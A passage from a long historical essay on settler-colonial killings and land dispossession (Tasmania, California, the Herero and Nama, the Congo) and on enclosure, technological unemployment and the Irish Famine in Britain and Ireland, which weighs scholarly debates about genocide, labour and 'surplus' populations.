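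Historians still argue about how many people settlers killed and what the government wanted. Keith Windschuttle found evidence for only about 120 killings. His critics answered that men who shot people on a remote sheep run had good reason not to record it. Henry Reynolds thinks Arthur wanted to end a war, not exterminate a people. Madley reads the declaration of martial law as implicit approval of ethnic cleansing, if not of genocide. Arthur's intentions seem to matter less for what happened on Flinders Island, where the government kept people for more than a decade while they died.

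The historian Adhikari's *‘We are Determined to Exterminate Them’* finds a similar sequence wherever farmers who raised animals for the world market met hunter-gatherers. Sheep and cattle need a lot of land and few workers, and cattle can walk to market, so the farmers spread quickly. Their animals fouled the water and trampled edible plants, while the farmers shot the game. Hungry hunter-gatherers then killed livestock, and the farmers, who lived far apart and were often deep in debt, took revenge on anyone they could find. Herders who kept animals mainly for their own use moved into hunter-gatherers' territory more slowly. They also drove hunter-gatherers off, but sometimes took them in as clients.

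Farmers who were not white also destroyed forager communities. The Griqua, for example, were mostly of mixed African and European descent. In 1830 a citizen of a Griqua state north of the Cape Colony reportedly said he was determined to kill all San foragers because they preyed on Griqua cattle. Within a few years, mounted Griqua raiders had destroyed the San communities within reach.

Sheep and cattle farmers moved into Queensland, in northeastern Australia, from about 1840. At the height of the land rush in the early 1860s, their frontier advanced by up to 300 km a year. The colony's Native Police, Aboriginal troopers under white officers, attacked Aboriginal people in the settlers' way. Adhikari estimates that Queensland had more than 250,000 Aboriginal people before colonisation and that their population had fallen by over 90% by 1900. The ethnographer Carl Lumholtz, who travelled there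 in the early 1880s, heard colonists say that Aboriginal people were unwilling to work and "hence they are not fit to live". In the north of the colony, he often heard that the only proper way to treat them was to shoot them all.

### California, 1846 to 1873

United States forces occupied Mexican California in 1846, and prospectors found gold two years later. The 1860 census counted about 380,000 people there, nearly all of them newcomers. Benjamin Madley told Karlin in *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide* that the Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873. He has documented more than 370 massacres and between 9,492 and 16,094 killings of California Indians. They killed fewer than 1,500 non-Indians in the same years.

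The killings he could document account for between 8% and 13% of the population decline of 120,000. Starvation, exposure, disease and births that never took place account for most of the rest. The campaigns contributed to these losses too. Militias and soldiers burned villages and winter food stores and drove the survivors into mountains and deserts, where people died of hunger and of illnesses they might otherwise have survived.

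State militias killed at least 1,342 people in 24 expeditions between 1850 and 1861, and the United States Army killed at least 1,688. Other killers, most of them vigilantes, were responsible for about two thirds of the minimum total of 9,492 documented deaths. USC Shoah Foundation's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians* describes one of the militias' worst attacks, on the last day of 1854, when 116 volunteers killed hundreds of Tolowa people and suffered one casualty.

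The state still played a large part in the vigilante killings. California law gave Indians almost no rights, so their killers rarely had to fear prosecution. In 1851 Governor Peter Burnett predicted that a war of extermination would continue until the Indians were extinct. Legislators raised up to $1.51 million for the militia, or at most about $1,100 for each person it killed. By 1863 the federal government had reimbursed the state more than $1 million. As in the removals of the 1830s, taxpayers elsewhere paid most of the cost of taking land for settlers.

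California settlers also used Indian workers. Ranchers had depended on them under Mexican rule, and an 1850 law let settlers take custody of Indian children and put convicted "vagrants" to work. Settlers acquired three or four thousand children, perhaps more. Some of the men who sold these children had first killed the children's parents. Demand for workers could therefore lead to killings, especially when employers preferred workers too young to run away.

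In *California's Yuki Indians*, Madley (2008) argues that the destruction of the Yuki of northern California meets the United Nations definition of genocide. That definition requires an intent to destroy a group "in whole or in part" through acts such as killing its members or forcibly transferring its children. The Yuki population fell from perhaps 12,000 in the mid-1850s to at most 300 about ten years later. The historian Gary Clayton Anderson prefers to call American policy ethnic cleansing because its main aim was to take land. But wanting the land doesn't rule out an intent to destroy the people on it, and in the Yuki case the two terms are hard to tell apart.

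### The Herero and Nama, 1904 to 1908

Germany claimed South West Africa, today's Namibia, in 1884. The Herero were cattle herders who lost most of their animals to a cattle plague in 1897 and much of their land to German traders and settlers. In January 1904 they rose up and killed more than 120 Germans. The Kaiser sent General Lothar von Trotha, who defeated them at the Waterberg plateau in August. His troops then drove the survivors into the Omaheke desert and kept them away from the waterholes. On 2 October Trotha announced that his men would shoot any Herero they found inside German territory, armed or not.

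The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had already objected in February that destroying the Herero would be a serious economic mistake, because the colony needed them to raise cattle and above all to work. He was content for them to be politically dead. When the German chancellor asked the Kaiser to cancel Trotha's order, he made a similar point, along with arguments about Christianity and Germany's reputation. The Kaiser agreed in December, when most of the victims were probably already dead.

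After that, the army put survivors into camps and rented many of them out. The Nama of the south had rebelled in October 1904, and Nama prisoners went to the camps too. Between January 1906 and June 1907, 2,014 prisoners worked on a railway in the south, and 1,359 of them died. The colony needed the railway and the workers, but the overseers did not feed or shelter the prisoners well enough to keep them alive.

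Settlers soon complained that they could not find workers. In 1907 the government required Africans over the age of seven to carry passes, barred them from owning land or large animals without permission, and let the police punish people without jobs as vagrants. Employers also brought in men from the far north of the colony and from South Africa.

By the two-line sum from the start, Germany would have done better to keep the Herero. Their labour was scarce, so p was high. The dry land could feed only so many cattle, so r was modest. The war cost nearly 600 million marks, more than 100,000 for every white inhabitant, so k was enormous. Isabel Hull's *Absolute Destruction* (2005) explains the outcome by the German army's habits. Its officers believed that a war had to end in total victory, and when the Herero escaped encirclement at the Waterberg, they pursued them with increasingly extreme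 violence. Racism made this easier. Madley quotes a missionary who wrote that settlers granted a native the right to exist only so far as he was useful to the white man, but Trotha did not spare the Herero even for their usefulness.

The table compares the declines in the three colonies and California. The first count in each row is an estimate. The 1911 counts for the Herero and Nama come from a colonial census that missed refugees abroad.

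| People | Before | After | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | 4,000–7,000 (1803) | 47 in government hands (1847) | about 99% |
| Aboriginal people in Queensland | over 250,000 (before 1840) | under 25,000 (about 1900) | over 90% |
| California Indians | 150,000 (1846) | 30,000 (1873) | 80% |
| Herero | 80,000 (1904) | 15,130 (1911) | 81% |
| Nama | 20,000 (1904) | 9,781 (1911) | 51% |

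Disease caused part of each decline, as it had in Spanish America. It caused a smaller share among the Herero, who died mostly of thirst, gunshots and conditions in the camps.

### How much land Native Americans lost

In 2021 Farrell, Burow and colleagues tried to measure the loss of land for nearly all tribes in the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii, in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*. They took each tribe's earliest recorded location from treaties, court cases, government schedules and the tribes' own publications, and noted every county where it had territory. Then they compared these counties with census maps of the land that federal and state governments recognise as tribal today.

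Tribes once had a recorded presence in 7.01 million square kilometres. Today they have a recognised presence in 0.43 million, a reduction of 93.9%. The better-known figure of 98.9% counts shared land once for every tribe that used it. For example, if five tribes used a county of 1,000 square kilometres and one of them still has 50, the loss on the map is 95%. Counting the county once for each tribe gives a starting total of 5,000 square kilometres, so the loss becomes 99%. Both figures are reasonable, since the lower one measures territory on a map and the higher one measures the land that tribes could use.

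Today, 42.1% of the tribes have no recognised land. The others have land that averages 2.6% of their historical area, and half of them have 0.4% or less.

Farrell and colleagues also report an average forced move of 239 km, with a median of 131 km. These figures measure the distances between every place where a tribe once lived and every place where it has land now, not the journeys people made. Suppose a tribe once held three counties, at 0, 100 and 200 km from its present reservation. Its average would be 100 km even if the people at the reservation never moved and only lost the outer counties. The Modoc removal was an actual journey of about 2,500 km, from the border of California and Oregon to Oklahoma.

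A tribe that used one corner of a county is counted as having used the whole county, which exaggerates the loss. But small tribes are missing from the old records, and today's total includes large areas of Oklahoma where tribes own little of the land. Both of these understate the loss. Even if the historical map showed twice the true area, the loss would still be 88%. The data don't show when each loss happened or what caused it.

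Today's tribal lands get about 23% less rain than the lands tribes historically held and are less likely to lie over oil or gas. They are also lower and flatter, which suits farming. Officials tended to send tribes to land the officials thought had little value, but they sometimes misjudged it, and some of the land in Oklahoma turned out to have a great deal of oil under it.

### Killing for gain, and elimination as a structure

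The sociologist Vahakn Dadrian sorted genocides by their purpose in *A Typology of Genocide* (1975). In his category of utilitarian genocide, the killers want control of economic resources. California mostly fits, since miners and ranchers wanted the rivers and valleys. The killing of the Herero is closer to retributive genocide, which punishes a group for challenging those in power. Latent genocide is destruction that nobody planned, and Flinders Island might belong there. One weakness of the utilitarian category is that its motive was present on nearly every frontier. Settlers in Canada wanted land too, but massacres were much rarer there.

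Wolfe offers a reason why the wish for gain so often leads to removal. A plantation owner lives off other people's work, so he loses if they all disappear. Settlers can work the land themselves or bring workers with them, so the people already on it are merely in the way. Wolfe concludes that "it is not the colonist but the native who is superfluous" (quoted in Davies 2023, *The World Turned Outside In*).

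He adds that "invasion is a structure not an event", and governments did go on trying to reduce the number of people with a claim to land after the frontier closed. In the United States, the Dawes Act of 1887 divided reservations into family plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers, and tribes lost about 90 million acres. In the Australian colony of Victoria, an 1886 law expelled most people of mixed descent under the age of 34 from Aboriginal reserves. Officials in both countries also took children away and placed them in boarding schools or with white families. Few of these measures killed anyone directly, but they all left fewer people with a claim to the land.

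American ideas about race fit the argument well. Wolfe says whites wanted more Black workers and fewer Indian landowners, and defined the two groups accordingly. One African ancestor was often enough to make a person Black, so the children of enslaved women added to their owners' labour force whoever the father was. Officials defined Indians by fractions of "Indian blood". Each marriage with an outsider lowered the children's fraction, until the grandchildren no longer counted as Indians with a right to land.

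### Rubber and the people who gathered it

Being needed did not protect people in the Congo Free State, just as it had not protected the Moriori or the people under the encomienda. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the state as his private possession from 1885 to 1908. Few Europeans settled there, and its profits came first from ivory and then from wild rubber, which only Africans gathered. Rubber exports grew from about 100 tonnes in 1890 to 6,000 tonnes in 1901.

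Each village had to deliver a quota of rubber, and soldiers and company guards took women hostage until the men came back with enough. They burned villages that resisted, and shot people or cut off their hands. Men who spent most of the month in the forest could not clear fields or hunt, so their families went hungry, and sleeping sickness spread among people who were weak or fleeing. Adam Hochschild, in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), suggests that the population fell by about half, or ten million people. Nobody had taken a census, and other estimates range from one to five million.

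The companies behaved as if they did not expect to stay long. Their men often killed the rubber vines to get more out of them, and everyone knew that plantations in Asia would soon compete. A small calculation shows why a short stay matters. One group in the earlier table produces 12 a year, of which 8 goes to feeding it and 1 to guarding it, leaving a yield of 3. Cutting its food from 8 to 2 raises the yield to 9 in the first year, but a third of the people then die or flee every year.

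| Years in control | Total gain if people get enough food | Total gain if a third are lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 5 | 15 | 23 |
| 9 | 27 | 26 |
| 15 | 45 | 27 |

In this example, a company earns more by destroying its workforce if it expects to stay for five years, but more by feeding it if it expects to stay for fifteen. This assumes that the company can't find replacements. If it can, as the railway builders in South West Africa could while the army kept taking prisoners, it has even less reason to keep anyone alive. So a need for labour protects people only when employers expect to need them or their children for a long time, and even then they get food but remain unfree.

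### Where the settlers needed workers

The most common objection to Wolfe's argument is that settlers used Indigenous workers nearly everywhere. Northern Australia had few white workers, so cattle stations there depended on Aboriginal stockmen, whom they paid mostly in rations. In some Queensland districts, settlers went from shooting Aboriginal people to hiring the survivors within a generation. Wolfe answered that settlers took such labour when it was useful but had not founded their colonies to get it.

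Later events on the cattle stations support him to some extent. In 1966 Gurindji stockmen went on strike in the Northern Territory, and an arbitration commission ruled that Aboriginal stockmen should get equal pay from the end of 1968. Many owners then dismissed their workers and told the families to leave, partly because they could now muster cattle with trucks and helicopters. The families had lived on that land long before there were any stations, but their place on it had come to depend on their labour being cheap. Still, labour shaped their lives for some eighty years, and a theory that treats it as a side issue leaves out a great deal.

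Fiji is harder to explain with Wolfe's argument. Britain took over the islands in 1874, after several thousand Europeans had arrived to grow cotton. The first resident governor, Arthur Gordon, stopped sales of land to settlers and restricted the hiring of Fijians on plantations. Planters brought in about 60,000 indentured labourers from India between 1879 and 1916 to work in the sugar industry, so they did not need the Fijians' labour. They did want the Fijians' land, yet Fijians kept more than four fifths of it.

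Several things set Fiji apart. Settlers were few and mostly in debt, Fijian chiefs had ceded the islands by agreement and could have made trouble, and Gordon answered to London. He also knew of the land wars in New Zealand and did not want to pay for one. Wolfe's defenders can reply that Fiji was never a settler colony, because it depended on imported labour and settlers never controlled it. That is fair as a definition, but if a colony counts as a settler colony only once the settlers have won, the theory can't explain why they won in Queensland and lost in Fiji.

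Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, criticises the leading scholars of the field that grew out of Wolfe's work for treating a place as a settler colony only where settlers became the majority and gained independence. Basing a theory on these successes tends to make success look inevitable. French Algeria had about a million settlers, who wanted much the same things as settlers in Australia, but these scholars leave it out because most of its settlers fled in 1962. Wolfe also left out South Africa, calling it a colony with settlers. In the first eleven years of the field's main journal, 84% of the articles covered just five countries (the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Israel/Palestine).

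A related problem is explaining change over time. Conflict in Tasmania stayed limited for well over a decade, until sheep farming began to expand rapidly around 1817, and then the island's people lost nearly everything in fifteen years. Britain had formally claimed their land the whole time. The historians Jeffrey Ostler and Nancy Shoemaker have proposed that settler colonialism is better described as a process than as a structure or an event. This seems right for Tasmania, where the price of wool and the number of sheep, rather than a constant wish for land, explain the timing.

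Other critics, many of them Indigenous scholars, object that Wolfe mistakes what settlers wanted for what they achieved. About 150,000 California Indians were living in the state when Karlin interviewed Madley, roughly as many as before the gold rush. Many tribes have kept governments, land claims and languages that officials expected to vanish. The historian Jean O'Brien notes that Wolfe accepted in principle that Indigenous people shaped events but rarely examined how. His defenders can reply that elimination persists as a policy because it has never fully succeeded. But if a people's disappearance and survival both count as evidence for his theory, it's hard to say what would count against it.

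Wolfe also divided everyone in a settler colony into natives and settlers. He counted enslaved Africans as settlers because their presence helped to dispossess Native people, even though they had not chosen to come. Lorenzo Veracini, the field's other leading figure, instead described three groups. His division makes the cotton South easier to understand, since enslaved people gained nothing from the land that Native farmers had lost.

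Davies goes further and thinks Wolfe's followers have reversed his argument. Wolfe started from settlers' desire for land and derived elimination from it. Later writers often start from the will to eliminate, which leaves that will unexplained and gives them no reason to study wages, debts or the price of wheat. Wolfe had once dismissed scholars who resisted the priority of elimination as taking "a settler perspective", but this remark about the critics doesn't answer their question of why settlers wanted much more land at some times than at others.

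Some of the emigrants had themselves been people Europe no longer needed. Landlords in Scotland and Ireland had evicted them, in some cases to make room for sheep.

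## Enclosure, machines and famine in Britain and Ireland, 1760 to 1880

The landlords who evicted those emigrants were subjects of the same crown as their tenants. They did not need the violence that settlers used on colonial frontiers, because the law already let an owner end a lease or divide a common. Between 1760 and 1880, a great many people in Britain and Ireland lost their livelihoods to sheep, textile machines and new farming methods. Most of them found other work, lived on relief or left, but about a million people died in the Irish famine.

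### Enclosure by act of Parliament

In 1750 more than a third of English parishes still had open fields and commons, according to an essay for the Hoover Institution. A farmer there owned strips of land scattered over several large fields, usually three. After the harvest, local people could graze animals on everyone's strips. They could also cut turf for fuel or dig clay on the commons. Many of these rights rested on custom, with no document to prove them. Enclosure abolished the rights and gave each owner a compact, fenced block of land.

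Landowners had always been able to enclose a whole parish if they all agreed. From about 1750, those who wanted to enclose could regularly get Parliament to overrule those who did not agree. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes the steps. The promoters hired a lawyer to draft a bill and posted a notice on the church door for three summer Sundays. They sent Parliament the draft and a list of the landowners, showing the value of each holding and whether its owner consented. A committee of members of Parliament (MPs) checked the bill against a long set of rules, and the House usually followed its advice. Commissioners, normally three, then heard people's claims, divided the land and laid out new roads.

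Parliament measured consent to enclosure by the value of land and commonly expected the owners of three quarters or four fifths of it to agree. Suppose one owner has half of a parish's land by value, two others have 15% each and twenty smallholders have 1% each. The three large owners together have 80%, so they can enclose the parish even if all twenty smallholders object. Labourers who used the common but owned no land had no say.

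Enclosure cost at least £12 an acre on average. A farmer with 20 acres owed about £240, almost five times his yearly income, and had to pay when the enclosure took place. He might have to sell his land even if the commissioners had treated him fairly, as most historians think they did. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the three economists cite earlier research on Northamptonshire, where the number of small landowners fell by 21% in enclosed parishes and did not change in the others.

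### Yields, inequality and migration

Comparing parishes enclosed by act of Parliament with the rest can mislead, because owners applied where they expected to gain, and in many other parishes they had already enclosed much of the land piecemeal. Heldring and colleagues therefore looked for an element of luck in which bills passed. Local MPs sat on the committees, and bills often failed on technicalities. For each parish, the researchers calculated how often petitions from nearby parishes with similar representation had succeeded, leaving out the parish itself. Owners who faced lenient MPs were more likely to get their act, whatever their soil was like.

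They had data on farming around 1830 for about 3,641 parishes, 1,163 of which had been through parliamentary enclosure. They estimate that it raised wheat yields by 45%. It also raised the Gini coefficient of land values by 22 percentage points, from an average of 0.74. (The coefficient is 0 if all holdings are worth the same and 1 if one owner has everything.)

The 45% gain applies to parishes where the committee's leniency decided whether they were enclosed. The estimated effect for an average parish is 75–78% smaller, or a gain of only about 10 or 11%. Older estimates vary widely. In 1808 Arthur Young, who wrote about farming at the time, claimed a gain of 50%, and several later studies put it at about 25%. The economic historian Robert Allen reported lower yields in enclosed parishes in a 1982 study, but a gain of just 1.9% in a 1992 one. The new method could give misleading results if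 MPs who got enclosure bills passed also brought their districts other benefits, though a number of local conditions that might have affected the gain from enclosure were unrelated to the committees' leniency.

More people left enclosed parishes than unenclosed ones, and those who left were more likely to go to industrial districts, which fits Marx's claim that enclosure created a workforce for the factories. But the migrants were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing, and Heldring and colleagues think they went to industrial districts mostly because these were close by. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argues that parliamentary enclosure did not drive workers off the land, since poor relief paid men to stay in the countryside.

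### The Highland Clearances

Landlords in the Scottish Highlands could evict most of their tenants without an act of Parliament, because those tenants had no legal right to stay. Clan chiefs had once valued tenants as soldiers. After the government broke the clans' military power in the 1740s, the chiefs wanted rent, and sheep farmers from the south offered far more than small tenants could pay. Between 1807 and 1821, managers of the Sutherland estate moved thousands of people from inland valleys to small plots on the coast. They burned house timbers so that nobody could move back in. One manager, Patrick Sellar, stood trial in 1816 over deaths during an eviction, and the jury acquitted him.

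At first, many landlords did not want these people to leave the country. In the west and on the islands, tenants gathered seaweed and burned it to make kelp, an ash used in glass and soap. Kelp was expensive during the wars with France, and making it took a lot of labour. Landlords rented out plots too small to live on, so that tenants had to work for them. They also lobbied for a law of 1803 that made the passage to America more expensive in the name of safety.

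Then peace and lower duties brought in cheaper substitutes, and the price of kelp collapsed in the 1820s. Landlords who had tried to keep their tenants now called them redundant and began to pay for them to emigrate. After potato blight struck in 1846, landlords and a charity helped more than 16,000 Highlanders to leave, according to T. M. Devine's *The Great Highland Famine* (1988). Some had to choose between emigrating and being evicted. In the earlier arithmetic, p had fallen. The tenants could do the same work as before, but nobody would pay much for what they made.

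### Malthus and the limits of food

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the clergyman Thomas Malthus blamed poverty on population growth. He argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production can at best grow by the same fixed amount every 25 years. After a century there would be 16 times as many people but only 5 times as much food. He argued that hunger, disease and war would keep the population from growing that much, unless people married later and had fewer children.

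Malthus thought people were surplus when there were too many for the food supply, whatever landlords or employers wanted. He wanted to phase out poor relief because he thought it let the poor marry early without increasing the supply of food. His theory described earlier centuries better than the nineteenth, and his prediction fared poorly in Britain. The population of England and Wales doubled from 8.9 million in 1801 to 17.9 million in 1851, and wages rose in the following decades.

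### The handloom weavers

In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. By about 1795 powered machines had cut that to 300 hours, according to figures in Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Many people who had spun at home lost that work, but the cheap yarn created demand for weavers, and weaving was easy to learn. Between about 1780 and 1800 weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Then their pay collapsed. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* retells this history as a lesson for AI.

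| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Weaver's weekly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | almost none | no figure |
| 1806 | 184,000 | very few | 240 pence (20 shillings) |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | no figure |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 99 pence |
| Early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | at least 100,000 | 75 pence |

Weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. The weavers made up for some of the loss by working longer, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day by the 1830s.

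Weavers' rates for muslin at Bolton were already falling soon after 1800, and in 1813 there was still only one power loom for every 88 handloom weavers. The early machines were hardly faster than a weaver at home. Acemoglu and Johnson mainly blame the power loom for the decline, but part of it must have had other causes, such as the ease of entering the trade, wartime disruption of exports and, after 1815, the return of discharged soldiers. Power looms then made recovery impossible. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a handloom weaver.

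Factories offered few jobs to handloom weavers. They employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Many handloom weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline. Parliament had rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808. By the early 1860s only a few thousand handloom weavers were left.

The spinners had been luckier because spinning machines created more work in weaving, which people still did by hand. When the power loom arrived, spinning was already mechanised, and no other trade nearby was growing fast enough to employ a couple of hundred thousand weavers.

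### Ricardo changes his mind

The economist David Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. He reasoned that if a machine put stocking makers out of work, the money that had paid them would still exist, and its owner would use it to hire people for something else. He withdrew this opinion in 1821, in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

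He imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities for his workers. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this, a profit of 10% on his capital, and has £13,000 left for next year's wages. One year he has half the workers build a machine.

| Year | Wages paid | Food and necessities produced | Machine built | Profit |
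|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | £13,000 | £15,000 | none | £2,000 |
| While half the workers build it | £13,000 | £7,500 | worth £7,500 | £2,000 |
| After | £5,500 | £7,500 | none | £2,000 |

In Ricardo's example, the capitalist is as rich as before, with £7,000 in buildings and tools, a £7,500 machine and £5,500 for wages. But the fund for wages has shrunk by 58%, because half the workers spent a year building the machine instead of producing food. His profit is the same, so he has no reason to object. Ricardo concluded that a machine could increase the income of owners and also "render the population redundant".

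He also gave an example from farming. If a farmer employs 100 men and can get more from his land by feeding horses with the food that supports 50 of them, he will replace those 50 men with horses.

Ricardo still opposed any attempt to discourage machinery. He argued that cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and hire again, that inventions came gradually, and that a country that refused them would drive its capital abroad. Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), thought machinery could lower general wages only in two exceptional cases, when building it takes workers away from making goods that workers buy, and when the machine itself uses up more of such goods than it produces.

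Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. In August 1819 cavalry charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people who were demanding political reform in Manchester, the centre of the cotton district, and killed up to 18 of them. The timing fits this explanation, but nobody has found direct evidence for it. Another economist, John Barton, had put a similar argument to Ricardo in 1817 without convincing him. Ricardo's chapter uses invented figures and does not mention handlooms.

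### Did wages fall behind?

Allen thinks that workers in general waited decades to share in the gains. In his 2009 article he calculates that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose only 12%. He calls this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. If workers started with 60% of national income, this gap would reduce their share to 60 × 1.12/1.46, or 46%. In Allen's own series, their share falls from about 60% to around half by the middle of the nineteenth century.

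New machines increased the demand for capital, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Owners saved and invested much of their profit. In Allen's account, wages rose along with productivity once there was enough capital for each worker. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker grew by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

Gregory Clark, another economic historian, believes that wages grew faster than this and output more slowly, and that workers therefore gained the most from the Industrial Revolution. Allen rejects Clark's figures for both. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees with Allen that workers' buying power lagged behind output but finds that their share of national income changed little. Both findings can be true if the goods workers buy become more expensive relative to the goods they make. Suppose a weaver makes 20% more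 cloth and his wage buys 20% more cloth. His employer's share has not grown, but if bread has become more expensive relative to cloth, the weaver's family may eat little better.

ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, cites Crafts's figures to show that wages grew only slightly less than output per worker from 1770 to 1820, by 12% compared with 16%. These figures leave out the 1820s and 1830s, and Allen finds no growth in real wages between 1800 and 1830. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, adds that slow wage growth may have been a good result for a country whose population was growing so fast.

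Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, still describes the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840, with growing inequality between workers. Nobody in this dispute denies what happened to the weavers, whose large trade was ruined while the country as a whole grew richer.

### Marx's reserve army

Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that employers keep producing a surplus of workers, even if food is plentiful, because growing firms spend a larger share of their capital on machines and a smaller share on wages. Suppose a firm with a capital of 100 spends half on machines and materials and half on wages. If its capital grows to 300 and it now spends five times as much on machines and materials as on wages, it still spends only 50 on wages, so its demand for labour has not grown. Marx called the surplus workers a relative surplus population,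 meaning that there are more of them than employers need at the time. He criticised Malthus for blaming the surplus on population growth itself.

Marx described three forms of it:

- The floating form consists of factory workers who lose their jobs and find new ones as trade changes, including boys whom employers dismiss when they grow up.
- The latent form consists of country people whom farming no longer needs and who will move to the towns when work appears.
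- The stagnant form consists of people with irregular work, very long hours and very low pay, often in their own homes.

By 1830 the handloom weavers had fallen into the stagnant form. Marx placed paupers below all three.

Marx thought that employers benefit from this "industrial reserve army" because unemployed people hold down everyone else's wages and factories can hire them at once when trade picks up. He quoted Herman Merivale, a colonial official, who warned that if Britain shipped off its unemployed in a slump, it would lack workers in the next boom and need a generation to replace them. Marx's reserve differs from the people Tania Li describes in rural Asia, whom nobody expects to hire.

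Marx expected the reserve of casual and unemployed workers, and its misery, to grow along with wealth. Such a reserve existed, but wages in Britain were rising when his book came out and kept rising afterwards. New industries took in far more people than his theory implies.

### The Irish Famine

Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845 and destroyed nearly the whole crop in 1846. About three million Irish people lived mainly on potatoes. Ireland had belonged to the United Kingdom since 1801, so one of the richest states in the world was responsible for relief. By 1851 about a million people had died, most of them from fevers and other diseases that spread among the hungry, and at least another million had emigrated. The population fell from 8.2 million in 1841 to 6.6 million in 1851.

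Robert Peel's government bought American maize. Lord John Russell's government, which took office in 1846, relied on public works, and by March 1847 more than 700,000 people were building roads and breaking stones for wages that often could not feed a family. It then switched to soup kitchens, which fed three million people a day at their peak in July 1847 and cost about £1.7 million in total.

The government closed the kitchens that autumn and shifted the cost of relief to Irish poor rates, a local tax on property. Parliament also barred anyone with more than a quarter of an acre from relief, so many families had to give up their land to eat. Landlords had to pay the entire rate on the smallest holdings, which gave them another reason to evict the tenants there. Many already wanted fewer tenants and more cattle. The police recorded the permanent eviction of about 250,000 people between 1849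 and 1854.

The approximate sums in this table come from the usual histories of the period.

| What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Treasury spending on Irish famine relief, 1845–50 | £8 million |
| Poor relief in England and Wales in a single year, 1817–18 | £7.9 million |
| Compensation to slave owners after abolition, 1830s | £20 million |
| The Crimean War, 1854–56 | £70 million |

The Treasury had meant much of its £8 million in relief as loans, and Irish ratepayers and landlords spent about as much again. Soup was cheap by comparison. If the kitchens had fed three million people throughout their five months, feeding that many for a full year would have cost about £4 million. They fed fewer for much of that time, so £8 million a year is perhaps a safer guess. Four more years at that rate would have cost £32 million, less than half of what Britain soon spent on the Crimean War.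 The state could clearly have afforded this, though soup would not have prevented every case of fever.

Most specialists do not think the famine was genocide, though Tim Pat Coogan argues that it was in *The Famine Plot* (2012), and the nationalist John Mitchel accused Britain of using it to destroy the Irish. Cormac Ó Gráda's *Black '47 and Beyond* (1999) finds no intention to exterminate anyone, and a government with that aim would hardly have fed three million people. Ministers and officials feared that relief would make the Irish dependent, and they wanted Irish landlords to pay for poverty the landlords had helped to create. Charles Trevelyan, who oversaw relief at the Treasury, thought Providence was using the famine to reform Irish society. A financial crisis in 1847 also made British taxpayers less generous.

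The argument that the famine was not genocide seems sound. But ministers had found a cheap way to feed people and gave it up while people were still starving. They could do this without wanting anyone to die, as long as other things mattered more to them than saving lives.

The same blight hit the Scottish Highlands, but few people starved there. Landlords, charities and the government fed the people at risk, who numbered fewer than 200,000, so the task was far smaller than in Ireland.

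### Why most of Britain's poor survived

English people had a claim to relief that the Irish lacked. From 1601, every English parish had to tax property to support its poor. Ireland had no poor law until 1838, and that law gave nobody a right to relief. This is how England and Wales could spend about as much on relief in one year without a famine as the Treasury spent on Ireland in five.

George Boyer, in *An Economic History of the English Poor Law* (1990), argues that farmers supported this relief because they needed labourers at harvest time but had little work for them in winter. Farmers dominated parish government, and other ratepayers shared the bill. Supporting a man through the winter was cheaper than losing him to a town. In the earlier arithmetic, p has to cover the whole year, because a labourer who produces nothing in January may still be worth feeding for his work in August.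 This doesn't explain relief for widows and the very old, whom nobody expected to work at the harvest. In 1834 Parliament made relief much harsher and tried to confine it to workhouses.

Britain's demand for workers also grew as factories expanded quickly from the 1820s and railways from the 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that the railways and heavy industry created new tasks for workers, whereas the power loom had mostly taken tasks away. They also stress that unions and wider voting rights later helped workers claim part of the gains. Millions of other people emigrated, which eased poverty in Britain partly by harming people elsewhere, because many emigrants went to land that settlers had taken by force from its inhabitants.

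Parliament lifted the ban on unions in 1824, though their funds had no secure legal protection until 1871. It set up factory inspections in 1833 and repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. Most working men in the towns could not vote until after 1867. By then average real wages had been rising for about a quarter of a century. Demand for labour seems to have raised wages first, and unions and votes probably mattered more for how people shared later growth.

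### The vote as a promise

Why did a parliament of landowners and factory owners give poorer men the vote at all? In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who also worked on the enclosure study, argue that the rich did it to prevent a revolution. Suppose the rich receive a share s of national income and a revolution would destroy a share d, leaving the rest to the poor. The poor get 1 − s now and would get 1 − d after a revolution. They gain by revolting if

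s > d

With s = 0.6 and d = 0.3, for example, they would have 70 out of every 100 units of income instead of 40.

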